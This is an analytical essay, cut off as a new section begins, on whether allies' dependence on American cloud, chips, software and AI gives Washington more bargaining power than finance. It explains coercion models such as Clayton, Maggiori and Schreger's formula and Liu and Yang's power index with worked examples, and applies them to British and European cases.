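# Technological dependence and financial weight as sources of power between the United States and its allies

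## What allies depend on, and how dependence becomes power

The United States and its allies trade, invest and plan their defence together, but on unequal terms. Allied governments, companies and armed forces do much of their daily work on chips, cloud services, software and artificial intelligence (AI) models that American firms supply and American law can reach. Allied investors also own a great deal of American debt and shares, and allied banks and exporters depend on the dollar. Political scientists and economists have long studied how such ties create bargaining power, and some now argue that technological ties give Washington more of it than financial ties do. This claim is hard to judge in the abstract because "dependence on American technology" covers everything from a ministry's email to the machines that train AI models.

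In Britain, this dependence extends to everyday government work. All Ministry of Justice staff have Microsoft's Copilot Chat for drafting, summarising and research, and the department was the first in government to pilot an enterprise version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to its *AI Action Plan Explorer*. Even the civil service's own AI toolkit, Humphrey, uses models from American firms, as Woutersen (2025) reported in *UK government AI uses models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*.

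GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from official guidance, relies on American firms for nearly everything except the guidance itself and the code that joins its parts, which a government team wrote. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2025, lists those parts. A user types a question into an app on an Apple or Android phone, and the system stores it in a database on Amazon's cloud. An Amazon model turns text into numbers so that the system can find matching passages in some 100,000 pages of guidance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the department reaches through Amazon's Irish region, then writes an answer from those passages. Staff study the questions and answers in BigQuery, a Google product. The trial was small, with at most 2,000 people over four weeks, but the team still described the service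 as an Amazon application with Anthropic models in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Email largely follows the same pattern. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined the public internet records of 19 departments and 10 local councils, which show where an organisation's mail goes and which outside services may act in its name. Of 2,823 connections, 466 led to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to Amazon. Two-thirds led to infrastructure that the public bodies still run themselves. But the American firms handle mail, sign-in and routing, and a department that loses access to those services can do little with its own servers. *Data dive* found that 28 of the 29 bodies use suppliers that American law can reach.

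These commitments can last for years. In March 2026 the British tax authority gave Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, a ten-year contract worth £472 million. AWS was the only bidder, and a committee of MPs cited the deal as an example of market failure, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The Dutch government also relies on American suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than half of the most important public cloud services that its bodies use, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dutch central government entered the cloud ill-prepared* (2025). For a quarter of the cloud services they reported, ministries could not say whether the service was public, private or hybrid.

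### How a good bargain can leave one side exposed

Customers entered these contracts voluntarily. They told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that cloud providers give them quality and innovation, according to its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), and there is no reason to doubt them. The theory of how dependence becomes power starts from this case, in which both sides benefit.

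The economist Albert Hirschman explained how dependence on trade becomes power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He had studied how Nazi Germany arranged its trade between the wars to gain as much power as possible over its neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises his argument that trade can benefit both partners unequally, and that this inequality is a source of power. Suppose a large country buys half of everything a small neighbour exports, and these goods make up one percent of the large country's imports. Both gain from the trade, but ending it would cause a crisis in the small country and only inconvenience the large one. Both governments know this, so the large country can ask for favours without mentioning trade. Political scientists call this asymmetric interdependence. Hirschman also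 devised a measure of concentration to capture it. Competition authorities now apply a version of that measure to firms, and Clayton and colleagues remark that few economists know it began as a measure of national power.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes a country's *sensitivity* to an outside shock, such as a stoppage, from its *vulnerability*. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly the shock hurts before the country has changed anything. Vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the country has adjusted, for example by finding another supplier or doing without. If two ministries lost the same cloud provider overnight, both would stop work the next morning. A ministry that had kept copies of its data and written its software to run anywhere would be back within weeks. If the other had spent ten years building on services that only that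 provider offers, it would be equally sensitive but far more vulnerable, and only it would still be making concessions a year later.

Market shares dominate the public debate, but they measure something closer to sensitivity than to vulnerability. Better evidence of vulnerability is how hard it is to leave a provider, and the CMA found that less than 1 percent of cloud customers switch in a year. Providers charge fees for moving data out, their interfaces differ, and staff who know one system may not know another. The low switching rate probably overstates how stuck allies would be, because it reflects ordinary commercial conditions, and a government facing a real cut-off would accept costs that no finance director would accept in a normal year. The rate also counts a move from Amazon to Microsoft as a switch. A competition regulator would consider that a success, but it does not help a government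 worried about Washington, because both companies are subject to US law.

Vulnerability can also fall while use keeps growing. In its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA reported that Amazon and Microsoft would drop their exit fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and that it expects AI coding agents to cut the work of moving, "at least to a degree". Vulnerability also varies by supplier. Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* argues that Palantir, the American data-analysis company whose place in the National Health Service has caused much of the British controversy, is one of several firms that sell such software and is replaceable. If so, Palantir may be one of the less dangerous suppliers to depend on, even though it attracts the most political anger.

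While Hirschman looked at dependence between two countries, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks in a 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence". Payment and data systems tend to develop a few large hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state whose law binds the hubs can shut users out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The US-led coalition used the chokepoint effect when it cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. Shutting users out, however, reduces what a state can monitor. *Europe's Trump Cards* (Sigl-Glöckner, Inan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Washington has held back from using its digital infrastructure against Europe partly because it would lose intelligence as well as revenue.

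In cloud and AI, the same pair appears as cut-off power, a government's legal ability to make its firms stop supplying or updating a service abroad, and data-access power, its legal ability to make them hand over data they hold there. The main instrument for data access is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities require American providers to disclose data wherever they store it, so keeping it in an Irish data centre doesn't protect it. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues think Washington has hardly used the act. They may be right, but the absence of known cases is weak evidence, because Computer Weekly points out that American agencies could in theory serve a secret warrant without the British authorities ever hearing of it. Using cut-off power, which the European debate calls the kill switch, would be much more visible. Besch and Varma (2026), in *Will American Power in Europe Run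 Out?*, note that Washington could merely slow essential services down, and they think the possibility alone already shapes what European governments buy.

### Who controls each layer of the stack

A technology stack is the set of layers a digital service rests on, from the tools that make chips up to the application on a user's screen. American control is least complete at the bottom. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI processors need. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these processors.

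Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues describe the United States as dominant in the data centres that house the chips and in the cables and satellites that connect them. Starlink is the dominant provider of satellite internet. Many of the data centres are in Europe, where American cloud companies invest about €10 billion every quarter, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Although the buildings are subject to European planning law, their owners are subject to American law.

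Computing power matters most for AI at this level. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Their figure comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. It combines the allies' protector with its chief rival, so it does not measure American dominance, although people sometimes read it that way. All other countries, including the allies, share the remaining tenth or so. China offers the allies little alternative to the United States. Brussels is moving to ban Huawei and other Chinese vendors from sensitive networks, and Besch and Varma argue that replacing American infrastructure with Chinese would exchange one vulnerability for a greater one.

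The cloud layer, where customers rent computing and storage instead of owning it, has the best figures, but they also cause the most confusion. Synergy Research Group found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the so-called hyperscalers, earn 70 percent of European revenue from cloud infrastructure services, a market worth €61 billion in 2024. Besch and Varma give the 70 percent as the share of "American firms", but it excludes smaller American companies. European providers hold 15 percent and smaller American and Asian firms hold the rest, so the total American share is between 70 and 85 percent. European providers held 29 percent in 2017. Their revenue more than tripled over the next seven years, but the market grew sixfold. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each have 2 percent of the European market.

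The CMA's numbers look different because it divides the market by type of service. It found that in the UK and the European Economic Area together, Microsoft and AWS each had between 30 and 40 percent of infrastructure as a service, meaning raw computing and storage, in 2024. In platform as a service, the tools developers use to build and run applications on top of that infrastructure, Microsoft had 20 to 30 percent and AWS 10 to 20. Google had 5 to 10 percent of each. Besch and Varma write that the two leaders control 60 to 80 percent of the British cloud market, a range that seems to come from adding up the infrastructure shares. The same sum for platform services gives 30 to 50 percent, but this lower figure understates dependence on the two companies. The CMA notes that the many smaller platform companies rely on infrastructure services themselves, and in such a concentrated market a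 good number of them must be renting from the firms they compete with.

The CMA put all British customers' spending on these services at £10.5 billion in 2024, while the MPs' committee put government cloud spending alone at about £10 billion a year. The two figures cannot cover the same spending, and the committee's presumably includes software and services that the CMA leaves out. The CMA's figure is the safer measure of the market's size.

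Allies also depend on American operating systems and office software. Apple and Google control the two systems on which nearly all phones run. The CMA describes Microsoft's products as core to the IT of most British businesses and of the public sector. It opened an investigation into Microsoft's position in 2026, partly because the company is building AI assistants into programs that office workers already use all day.

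Frontier models come from a small number of firms in the United States and China. Allies can partly escape dependence at this layer, unlike at the lower ones, because some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model without permission. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly assessed one of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it got all the way through a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. An ally that lost access to American models would therefore lose some capability, but not all of it. It would still need chips, and a lot of them to run a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion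 parameters.

Roughly three-quarters of listed European firms rely on American technology, according to a Future of Technology Institute report cited by Besch and Varma. The share is above 90 percent in Iceland, Norway, Ireland, Finland and Sweden. These figures count a firm that would lose a few convenient tools the same as one whose production would halt, so they show how many firms depend on American technology but very little about how heavily they depend on it.

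Strength in one layer also helps a company in the others. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how a company that already owns a cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for itself, attract developers with free credits, and put its own AI model into software that customers already use. A European rival that does well at one layer usually still buys from American firms at the layer beneath.

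### Resources, leverage and two kinds of financial weight

Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues start from the point that a state can have enormous resources and still be unable to get its way. They compare countries by the size of their economies and defence budgets, the international use of their currencies, their chip sales and their energy production. On that rough index, the ten largest European economies combined do not match the United States. But a government cannot threaten another with its GDP, only with actions such as closing its market or withholding something the other side needs. They reserve the word *leverage* for the capacity to impose a cost on someone else without suffering a proportionate cost oneself.

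By that definition, a 70 percent market share is not enough to give a state leverage. Clayton and colleagues call an input a chokepoint only when the state threatening to withhold it has a dominant share of the target's supply and the target would struggle to find a substitute. Economists have since built both conditions into a formula. The state making the threat must also be able to bear the consequences, which constrains the United States because Europe is the largest foreign market for American technology firms. However, threats are stronger in combination. Clayton and colleagues use the word *hegemon* for a country that controls many such inputs and can threaten to withhold them together. That describes the United States, with its chips, cloud services, payment systems and military protection, better than any single market share does.

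Finance needs the same treatment, and there the vocabulary causes trouble, because people use "financial weight" for two things that work in opposite directions.

*Creditor leverage* would belong to the allies. European investors alone hold some $15 trillion of American financial assets, and in theory allies could sell US government bonds, or buy fewer of them, to push up Washington's borrowing costs until it relented. *Dollar leverage* is the United States' control over who may use dollar payments, banks and lending. Washington has used it to impose sanctions on Iran and Russia, and to press the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to Huawei, an example of the panopticon effect in finance. In a crisis, this leverage extends to the Federal Reserve's swap lines, which let foreign central banks obtain dollars in exchange for their own currency. The Fed set up or enlarged such lines with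 fourteen central banks in March 2020, and Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues report doubts that it would do so unconditionally again.

Clayton and colleagues put the share of financial services controlled by "the US and its allies" at upwards of 80 to 90 percent in many countries. That combined share is the right measure when a coalition wants to put pressure on Russia. When the target is itself an ally, part of the share belongs to the target's own banks and clearing houses, so the share Washington could withhold alone must be smaller, though we can't tell from the figure how much smaller. The 70 percent share for cloud needs no such adjustment because all three companies are American, so the dollar system may be a weaker chokepoint against allies than a comparison of the two figures suggests.

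The claim that technology outweighs finance can therefore mean two different things. If finance means creditor leverage, the claim is that losing American chips or models would move an ally more than losing allied lenders would move Washington, which bears on who would win a confrontation. If finance means dollar leverage, the claim only ranks two instruments that the United States holds. Even if the dollar proved the stronger of the two, the United States would be no weaker and its allies no less exposed. Evidence about one comparison may therefore have little bearing on the other. A week in which a bond sell-off made a president retreat, for example, is evidence about creditor leverage but tells us little about dollar leverage.

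The two American instruments are also less separate than the ranking implies. Sanctions are the standard tool of dollar leverage, but in 2025 US sanctions on the International Criminal Court disrupted the chief prosecutor's Microsoft email, as Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues recount.

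## How economists measure the power that dependence gives

How much an ally would concede to keep its American technology depends on how much it would lose without it. Full cut-offs between allies are so rare that economists have to estimate this loss from other evidence, mainly how much each country buys from whom and how readily buyers change supplier. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have taken this approach furthest. They modelled how a hegemon gets its way by threatening to withhold what it sells, and derived a formula for the loss that needs only trade data and a few assumptions.

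### Comply, or lose access

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, describe a game with three stages. Governments first set taxes, subsidies and restrictions for their own firms, knowing that the hegemon may try to coerce those firms later. The hegemon then makes an offer to each foreign firm that buys from it. Finally, everyone produces and consumes.

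The offer combines a demand with a threat. The hegemon may demand money, a change in what the firm buys and from whom, or a political concession. A firm that refuses loses every input the hegemon controls, including inputs from foreign companies that depend on the hegemon and will go along with the punishment.

The firm therefore compares two outcomes. Call its profit V if it keeps all its inputs and changes its purchases as the hegemon asks, and call the payment T. Its profit after a refusal is V°, which it earns without the hegemon's inputs but after rearranging its production as well as it can. The firm accepts if

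V − T ≥ V°

The hegemon has no legal authority over a foreign firm, so the firm will accept a demand only if complying is at least as good for it as refusing. Economists call this the participation constraint. Suppose a firm earns 100 with American software (V) and would earn 70 without it (V°). It will give up as much as 30 to keep the software, but if Washington asks for 31, it will do without. The gap between V and V° is the most the hegemon can demand, and this is what Clayton and colleagues mean by power.

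In the model the hegemon makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it asks for the full gap of 30. The firm keeps 70, the same as it would have earned without the software. If better software lets the firm earn 120, the hegemon asks for 50. Only a better alternative helps the firm, because it raises V°. Allied governments therefore have a reason to support home suppliers that are worse than American ones, and the hegemon has a reason to keep its products cheap and discourage rivals. The hegemon can also gain by promising to ask for less than the maximum, since its customers then have less reason to leave. Real bargains are rarely so one-sided, so the gap is best read as the most the hegemon could get.

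*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same three economists, shows that a hegemon can demand more when it threatens to withhold several inputs together, such as dollar finance and semiconductors. This makes it harder to rank technology against finance, because an observer can't tell from an ally's concession which part of a joint threat moved it.

That paper also explains why a hegemon can gain more from a concession than the target loses by making it. Its example is the American campaign to stop European firms from using network equipment made by China's Huawei. A European operator that dropped Huawei counted only its own costs. But the equipment becomes more useful as more operators adopt it, so each operator that left made Huawei less attractive to the rest, including those in countries where Washington had little influence. Washington could therefore gain a large strategic benefit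 from many firms' concessions, even though each firm had only a modest private reason to resist.

A government is a harder target in this respect because it can take the wider consequences into account. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* that pressing a government sacrifices part of the hegemon's advantage, but that the government may be able to influence domestic firms the hegemon can't easily reach.

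Most disputes between Washington and its allies are between governments, and an appendix to the coercion paper adapts the participation constraint to them. In this version, the largest political action a government will take equals its economic gain from the hegemon's input divided by how much it dislikes each unit of that action. With the same dependence, the hegemon can therefore win a big concession on a United Nations vote that the government hardly minds losing, but almost nothing on a matter its voters care deeply about. An estimate that an ally would lose, say, 5 percent of its income is not enough to predict what it would concede, because the prediction also depends on how much the ally dislikes the concession.

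### From spending shares to a number

V° is difficult to measure because nobody observes it unless a cut-off happens. Clayton and colleagues therefore assume that inputs combine with a constant elasticity of substitution, a single number for how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If it is 6, a supplier whose price rises by 1 percent relative to a rival's will sell about 6 percent less relative to that rival. If it is 1, buyers spend the same share of their budget on each supplier regardless of prices, so they find it very hard to do without any of them.

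Under this assumption, what a country spends on each supplier before a cut-off is enough to calculate its loss afterwards, given the elasticities. Nobody has to measure how productive each supplier is, because the spending shares already reflect it. The version of the formula that the three economists use for their main estimates, with simpler labels, is

Power = [β / (1 − β)] × Σ Ω × [1 / (1 − ς)] × ln[1 − R + R × (1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1))]

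Its symbols have the following meanings:

- Power is the logarithm of profit with access to all inputs minus the logarithm of profit without the hegemon's inputs.
- β describes returns to scale. The economists set it at 0.8, so that 10 percent more of every input yields about 8 percent more output.
- Σ means adding up the results for two groups of inputs, finance and everything else.
- Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes to a group.
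- R is the share of spending within the group that goes to foreign suppliers.
- ω is the share of this foreign spending that the hegemon controls.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers from different foreign countries, set at 1.78 for finance and 6 for everything else.
- ς is the elasticity between home and foreign supplies, set at half of σ because a home product tends to be a poorer replacement for foreign ones than they are for each other.
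- ln is the natural logarithm.

The term 1 − ω is the part of foreign supply that remains after the hegemon withdraws, and the exponent turns this loss of choice into a rise in costs. R accounts for the home suppliers that the hegemon can't cut off, and Ω accounts for the group's importance in the target's budget. The factor at the front equals 4 when β is 0.8, so a 1 percent rise in costs reduces profits by about 4 percent. Profits are only part of national income, so Clayton and colleagues warn against reading the results as losses to a whole economy without first scaling them down.

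They use this formula to estimate that finance is an important source of American power, while nearly all of China's comes from goods. These estimates need some care when applied to allies. In one version, the United States acts with a coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea, so its allies help make the threat instead of facing it. In the other version, it acts alone and South Korea is among the targets. The published country lists still leave out individual euro-area members, because their trade is so integrated that the economists regard them as more like regions of a larger economy.

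### A worked example

A simpler case, with illustrative numbers, shows how the formula behaves. A firm spends a share *a* of its costs on one input, say cloud computing. The hegemon supplies a share *s* of that input, and the elasticity of substitution between suppliers is *e*, which must be above 1.

When the hegemon withdraws, the remaining suppliers are those that used to receive only 1 − *s* of the spending. The effective price of the input is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*), raised to the power 1/(*e* − 1). This isn't a price that anyone would see on an invoice. It is what it would cost the firm to get the same usefulness out of a narrower and less suitable choice of suppliers. As the input makes up only a share *a* of costs, the firm's total costs rise by about

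*a* × [−ln(1 − *s*)] / (*e* − 1)

Clayton and colleagues use the same simplification, an elasticity of 1 between home and foreign supplies, to explain their own results. The answer is in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small; a rise of 15 log points is about 16 percent. The table is for an input that makes up 5 percent of costs.

| Hegemon's share of supply | Elasticity | Effective price of the input | Rise in total costs (log points) | Fall in profit if β = 0.8 |
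|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 20 times higher | 15.0 | 45% |
| 85% | 2 | 6.7 times higher | 9.5 | 32% |
| 70% | 2 | 3.3 times higher | 6.0 | 21% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 11.1 times higher | 12.0 | 38% |
| 95% | 4 | 2.7 times higher | 5.0 | 18% |

The first three rows show how steeply the hegemon's power falls when a rival supplier first gains market share. If the hegemon's share drops from 95 to 85 percent, the loss it can threaten falls by 5.5 points. A further drop of 15 percentage points, to 70 percent, reduces that loss by only another 3.5 points. At a 95 percent share, each additional percentage point adds six times as much to the hegemon's power as it does at 70 percent.

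The rival gains much less power than the hegemon loses. With an elasticity of 2, a supplier with 5 percent of the market can threaten a loss of about 0.3 points, and one with 15 percent can threaten about 0.8. So when the rival's share grows from 5 to 15 percent, the loss it can threaten rises by about half a point, while the loss the hegemon can threaten falls by 5.5 points. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with a 10 percent share may be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure without becoming vulnerable to the alternative supplier.

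This is encouraging for Europe, whose own providers have 15 percent of its cloud market. But the alternative has to be outside the hegemon's reach, so a ministry that divides its work between Amazon and Microsoft hasn't reduced *s* at all. The 15 percent is also an average over many services, which can hide chokepoints. European firms may do well in basic storage and offer almost nothing in the services on which a particular hospital or bank has built its systems. Clayton and colleagues find the same problem in goods trade, where the controlled shares move towards 100 percent as they divide industries more finely.

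The last two rows show that poor substitutes can matter more than market share. A hegemon with 70 percent of a market in which customers find it hard to switch can threaten a loss of 12.0 points, compared with only 5.0 for one with 95 percent of a market in which switching is easy. The familiar 70 percent figure for the American hyperscalers in Europe could therefore mean a lot of power or rather little, depending on how easily customers can switch, which market-share reports don't show.

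An ally can therefore also protect itself without building its own cloud industry. If better portability raised the elasticity from 1.5 to 2, the loss at a 70 percent share would halve, from 12.0 to 6.0 points. To halve it through new suppliers alone, the ally would have to cut the American share to about 45 percent. By this arithmetic, common data formats and rules against exit fees could do as much good as a European hyperscaler, but only if customers have a provider outside Washington's reach to switch to.

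The results are less trustworthy at the extremes. The calculated loss grows without limit as the hegemon's share approaches 100 percent, or as the elasticity approaches 1, where losing even a tiny supplier would stop production. Real firms would find some way to keep producing, and Clayton and colleagues accept that a model with a changing elasticity would be more realistic in such cases. But these are the cases people mean when they talk about chokepoints. The formula is good evidence that power rises very steeply near full control, but much weaker evidence of how high it gets.

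### When the target can hit back

The firm in this model can refuse but can't retaliate. Allied governments can retaliate because they also control things that Americans need. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, build retaliation into their measure.

In their model, two countries place import orders with each other, and then a dispute may break out. Either government can pay a fixed cost to open negotiations and threaten to withhold its exports in one sector. The other can make the same kind of threat, and neither country's buyers can rearrange their orders in time. The governments then bargain and split the benefit of avoiding sanctions, so neither imposes them. The amount one side can extract depends on the difference between the two threats.

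Liu and Yang turn this into an index in two steps. They first measure how dependent country *n* is on country *i*:

Dependence of *n* on *i* = Σ (1/θ) × (*n*'s imports from *i* in a sector ÷ *n*'s total imports)

Here Σ adds up all the sectors, and θ is the trade elasticity of each one, which equals the elasticity of substitution minus 1. Dividing by θ gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They then subtract the dependence that runs the other way:

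Power of *i* over *n* = dependence of *n* on *i* − dependence of *i* on *n*

Suppose an ally buys 20 percent of its imports from the United States in a sector with a θ of 1, which gives a dependence of 0.20. The United States buys only 2 percent of its imports from the ally, but these are specialised machines with a θ of 0.25, which gives a dependence of 0.08. American power over the ally is the difference, 0.12. If the machines were harder to replace, with a θ of 0.1, the ally's small exports would cancel out the American advantage. This invented example shows why a country with one product that is hard to replace, such as the Netherlands with ASML's chipmaking machines, can have more bargaining power than its size suggests.

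The two measures are nearly the same when a supplier's share is small. In that case −ln(1 − *s*) is almost equal to *s*, and the cost formula in the worked example becomes the share divided by the trade elasticity, as in Liu and Yang's index. Liu and Yang's exact expression for the loss also contains a logarithm, but they replace it with a straight line because most import shares are low. This is reasonable for a typical pair of countries, but near a chokepoint it can understate the threat about threefold. At a share of 95 percent, the logarithm gives 3.0 and the simple share gives 0.95.

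### Evidence that power brings governments to the table

Liu and Yang test their measure against what governments do, which is their great advantage. They calculate it for pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021, using a database of goods trade that covers about 200 countries. For diplomacy, they use the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which automatically scans newspaper articles and sorts the reported events by type, from appeals for economic cooperation to threats. They report 6.7 million events between 23,516 pairs of countries in their data section, but 19 million events in their introduction. For the main tests, they drop the most extreme events, such as those involving military force.

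They then compare each pair of countries with itself over time. When the gap in power within a pair widens by one standard deviation, a typical amount for that pair, the two countries' diplomatic contacts increase by 38.4 percent the following year, or by 18.8 percent when measured at the median. This holds after they account for the pair's total trade and the difference in size between the two economies.

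Diplomacy might be causing the trade, so Liu and Yang predict changes in power from what each country imported in the late 1990s and how its suppliers' shares of world markets developed afterwards. A current dispute could hardly influence either. The predicted changes in power also lead to more contact. The effect is stronger in sectors with low trade elasticities, where goods are hard to replace, which suggests that this difficulty matters to diplomats and is the best evidence so far for the second lesson of the worked example.

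Liu and Yang's finding of more contact supports the claim that unequal dependence gives governments something to negotiate about, but it doesn't show who makes the concessions. The events include friendly talks as well as angry ones, and Liu and Yang say they can't judge the outcomes because nobody knows what would have happened without the meetings.

It may not carry over fully to allies either. Among the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before 2000, Liu and Yang find no clear link between power and diplomatic contact, which they attribute to the strong norms and restrictions on how members deal with each other. Their model treats allies similarly, as pairs in which one side could extract a lot from the other but disputes rarely arise. On this view, American power over Europe and Japan could go unused for decades and then start to matter without any change in trade,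 because disputes had become more likely.

Liu and Yang also examine the opposite threat, refusing to buy. They expect it to be weaker, because an exporter can often use its workers for something else while an importer is left without the goods. In their data, buyer power has about half the effect of seller power, and the effect isn't always statistically significant. They leave buyer power out of their index, so the index is of little use for studying tariffs, which work by making it harder to sell to the country that imposes them.

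### What the measures miss

By Liu and Yang's index, the United States has less power over almost every country than its economic size would suggest, and China had the advantage over the United States from 2001 to 2020. These results seem at odds with Europe's dependence on American cloud services, largely because the index covers only goods. It leaves out cloud services, software subscriptions, AI models and payment systems, which make allies dependent on American firms. It can also attribute power over chips to the wrong country. When a Taiwanese factory makes a processor that Nvidia designed, the trade figures record a Taiwanese export, although American law may determine who can have it.

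Clayton and colleagues include services, but their data on services are weaker than their data on goods because statisticians often rely on surveys and fill the gaps with estimates. Trade figures also classify sellers by where they are resident. If a British ministry pays the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company, the purchase normally counts as an import from Ireland, not the United States. Maggiori, Schreger and two co-authors have reworked international investment figures by companies' nationality, according to GCAP, their research project. The power formula uses trade figures without a similar correction.

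A more basic problem is how Clayton and colleagues set the elasticity for technology. In their main estimates, they group software and cloud services with cars, food and everything else outside finance, and give the whole group an elasticity of 6. They also try a version with 45 separate industries, but the elasticity estimates they use cover only 23, nearly all in manufacturing. The rest, apart from finance, again get 6. So they assume that a cloud platform is about as easy to replace as an average manufactured good, and far easier than a bank.

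This assumption greatly affects the results. In the earlier example, where an input makes up 5 percent of costs and the hegemon supplies 85 percent of it, losing that supply raises costs by 1.9 log points with the elasticity of 6. With the 1.78 that the economists use for finance, it raises them by 12.2. Their results therefore don't prove that finance gives Washington more power than technology does. The economists may be right about finance, but they haven't measured how replaceable cloud services and AI models are.

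Spending is also a poor guide to how much depends on a piece of software. Suppose a government department spends a thousandth of its budget on the service that lets its staff sign in. With a 95 percent American share and an elasticity of 2, the worked example's formula gives a loss of only 0.3 log points, but without the service nobody could log in. Free software is even harder to measure this way because it may not appear in spending figures at all.

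These measures also leave out the time it takes to switch. Clayton and colleagues deliberately look at the medium run, in which firms have adjusted their purchases but nobody has had time to build a new payment system or cloud industry. This excludes the chaos of the first weeks, when a government may be most willing to give in, and the relief that comes years later once new suppliers exist. *Political Power in International Trade* (2026) instead looks at the short run, which is closer to what Keohane and Nye call sensitivity. It simulates 9,480 cut-offs in the world economy of 2022 and finds that dependence is markedly one-sided. None of these measures follows a country from the first day of a cut-off to its recovery, so they cannot be used to work out how long an ally would have to hold out before the threat lost most of its force.

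These measures leave out the power that comes from access to data, because they include only what a target loses when a service stops. An ally with good backups might lose little from a cut-off, so Washington's estimated power over it would be low, no matter how many of its files an American provider held.

A large possible loss gives leverage only if the target believes that the hegemon might inflict it. Clayton and colleagues avoid this problem by having the hegemon threaten firms one at a time, each so small that cutting it off does the hegemon no harm. But cutting off Germany would cost American companies a great deal of revenue and give every other ally a reason to look for new suppliers. Liu and Yang calculate that an exporter's own losses are small compared with the target's, but their result assumes that the target buys only a small part of the exporter's output. That assumption is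 doubtful for American technology firms, whose largest foreign market is Europe.

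## The view that technology gives more power than money

Besch and Varma's June 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, covers American military, economic, technological and soft power. They conclude that American leverage over Europe is "deepest, easiest to operationalize, and hardest for Europe to escape" in technology. They accept that cutting Europeans off would also hurt the United States, because American technology firms earn so much in Europe. As AI becomes essential to economies, governments and armies, they think dependence on American technology may overtake the security guarantee as Washington's greatest source of leverage.

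This forecast compares technology with military protection, not with money. Technology could also overtake military protection as a source of American power without getting any stronger, because Besch and Varma expect Europe to need American forces less. The EU's members spent $402 billion on defence in 2024, 19 percent more than the year before. Besch and Varma think that with enough political will and money, Europe could end a substantial share of its military dependencies by 2030, though not the nuclear one.

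Their study ranks economic power, including dollar finance, below technology. This implies that technology gives more power than money, but they don't argue for that claim. They write that the dollar lets Washington impose costs faster than Europe can protect itself, which is close to what they say about technology. They also call the kill switch unique to technology, but include payment systems among the services that Washington could interrupt.

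Their case is still worth taking apart, because most of its premises are about technology itself and don't depend on what one compares it with. A similar case appears in ECFR's *Get over your X*, a plan by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think-tank, for reducing Europe's reliance on American technology. Together they rest on five premises:

1. Customers use the technology every hour, so losing it hurts at once.
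2. Replacing it takes years.
3. Washington only has to give orders to a handful of firms, and they must obey.
4. It can aim an order at one person, an institution or a whole country.
5. AI is widening the gap between the United States and its allies.

### Losing a service and replacing it

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity, is a useful test because Washington has put it under pressure. A source told JusticeInfo, in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, that the court needs digital systems to pay its staff, run its security and even organise its catering. Not every organisation is so dependent. ECFR reports that only 52 percent of European businesses used cloud services in 2024, though many of the others will have a bank or supplier that uses them.

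The first premise is therefore reasonably sound, but it only separates technology from one kind of financial weight, holdings of American government bonds, which nobody needs for daily work. People do need to make and receive payments, so the same premise also supports the view that the dollar gives leverage.

Some layers of technology take longer to replace than others. Europe's planned alternative to Starlink, IRIS2, will have 290 satellites, compared with Starlink's 8,000, and the European Council on Foreign Relations doesn't expect it to operate before 2031, four years later than planned. The EU wants a fifth of world chip manufacturing by 2030, but its auditors forecast 11.3 percent.

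Office software is easier to replace than specialised systems. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. In 2022 the court had also signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for an American cloud system in which the prosecutor's lawyers store, search and analyse evidence. Moving that system in the middle of a trial would be far riskier than teaching staff to use a new word processor. Replacing American satellites, advanced chips and specialised systems that hold a lot of data would therefore take years, but much of the technology that people use every day could be replaced sooner.

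### How Washington can cut a customer off

The American government's two main legal tools for this are sanctions and export controls, as Chavez explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026).

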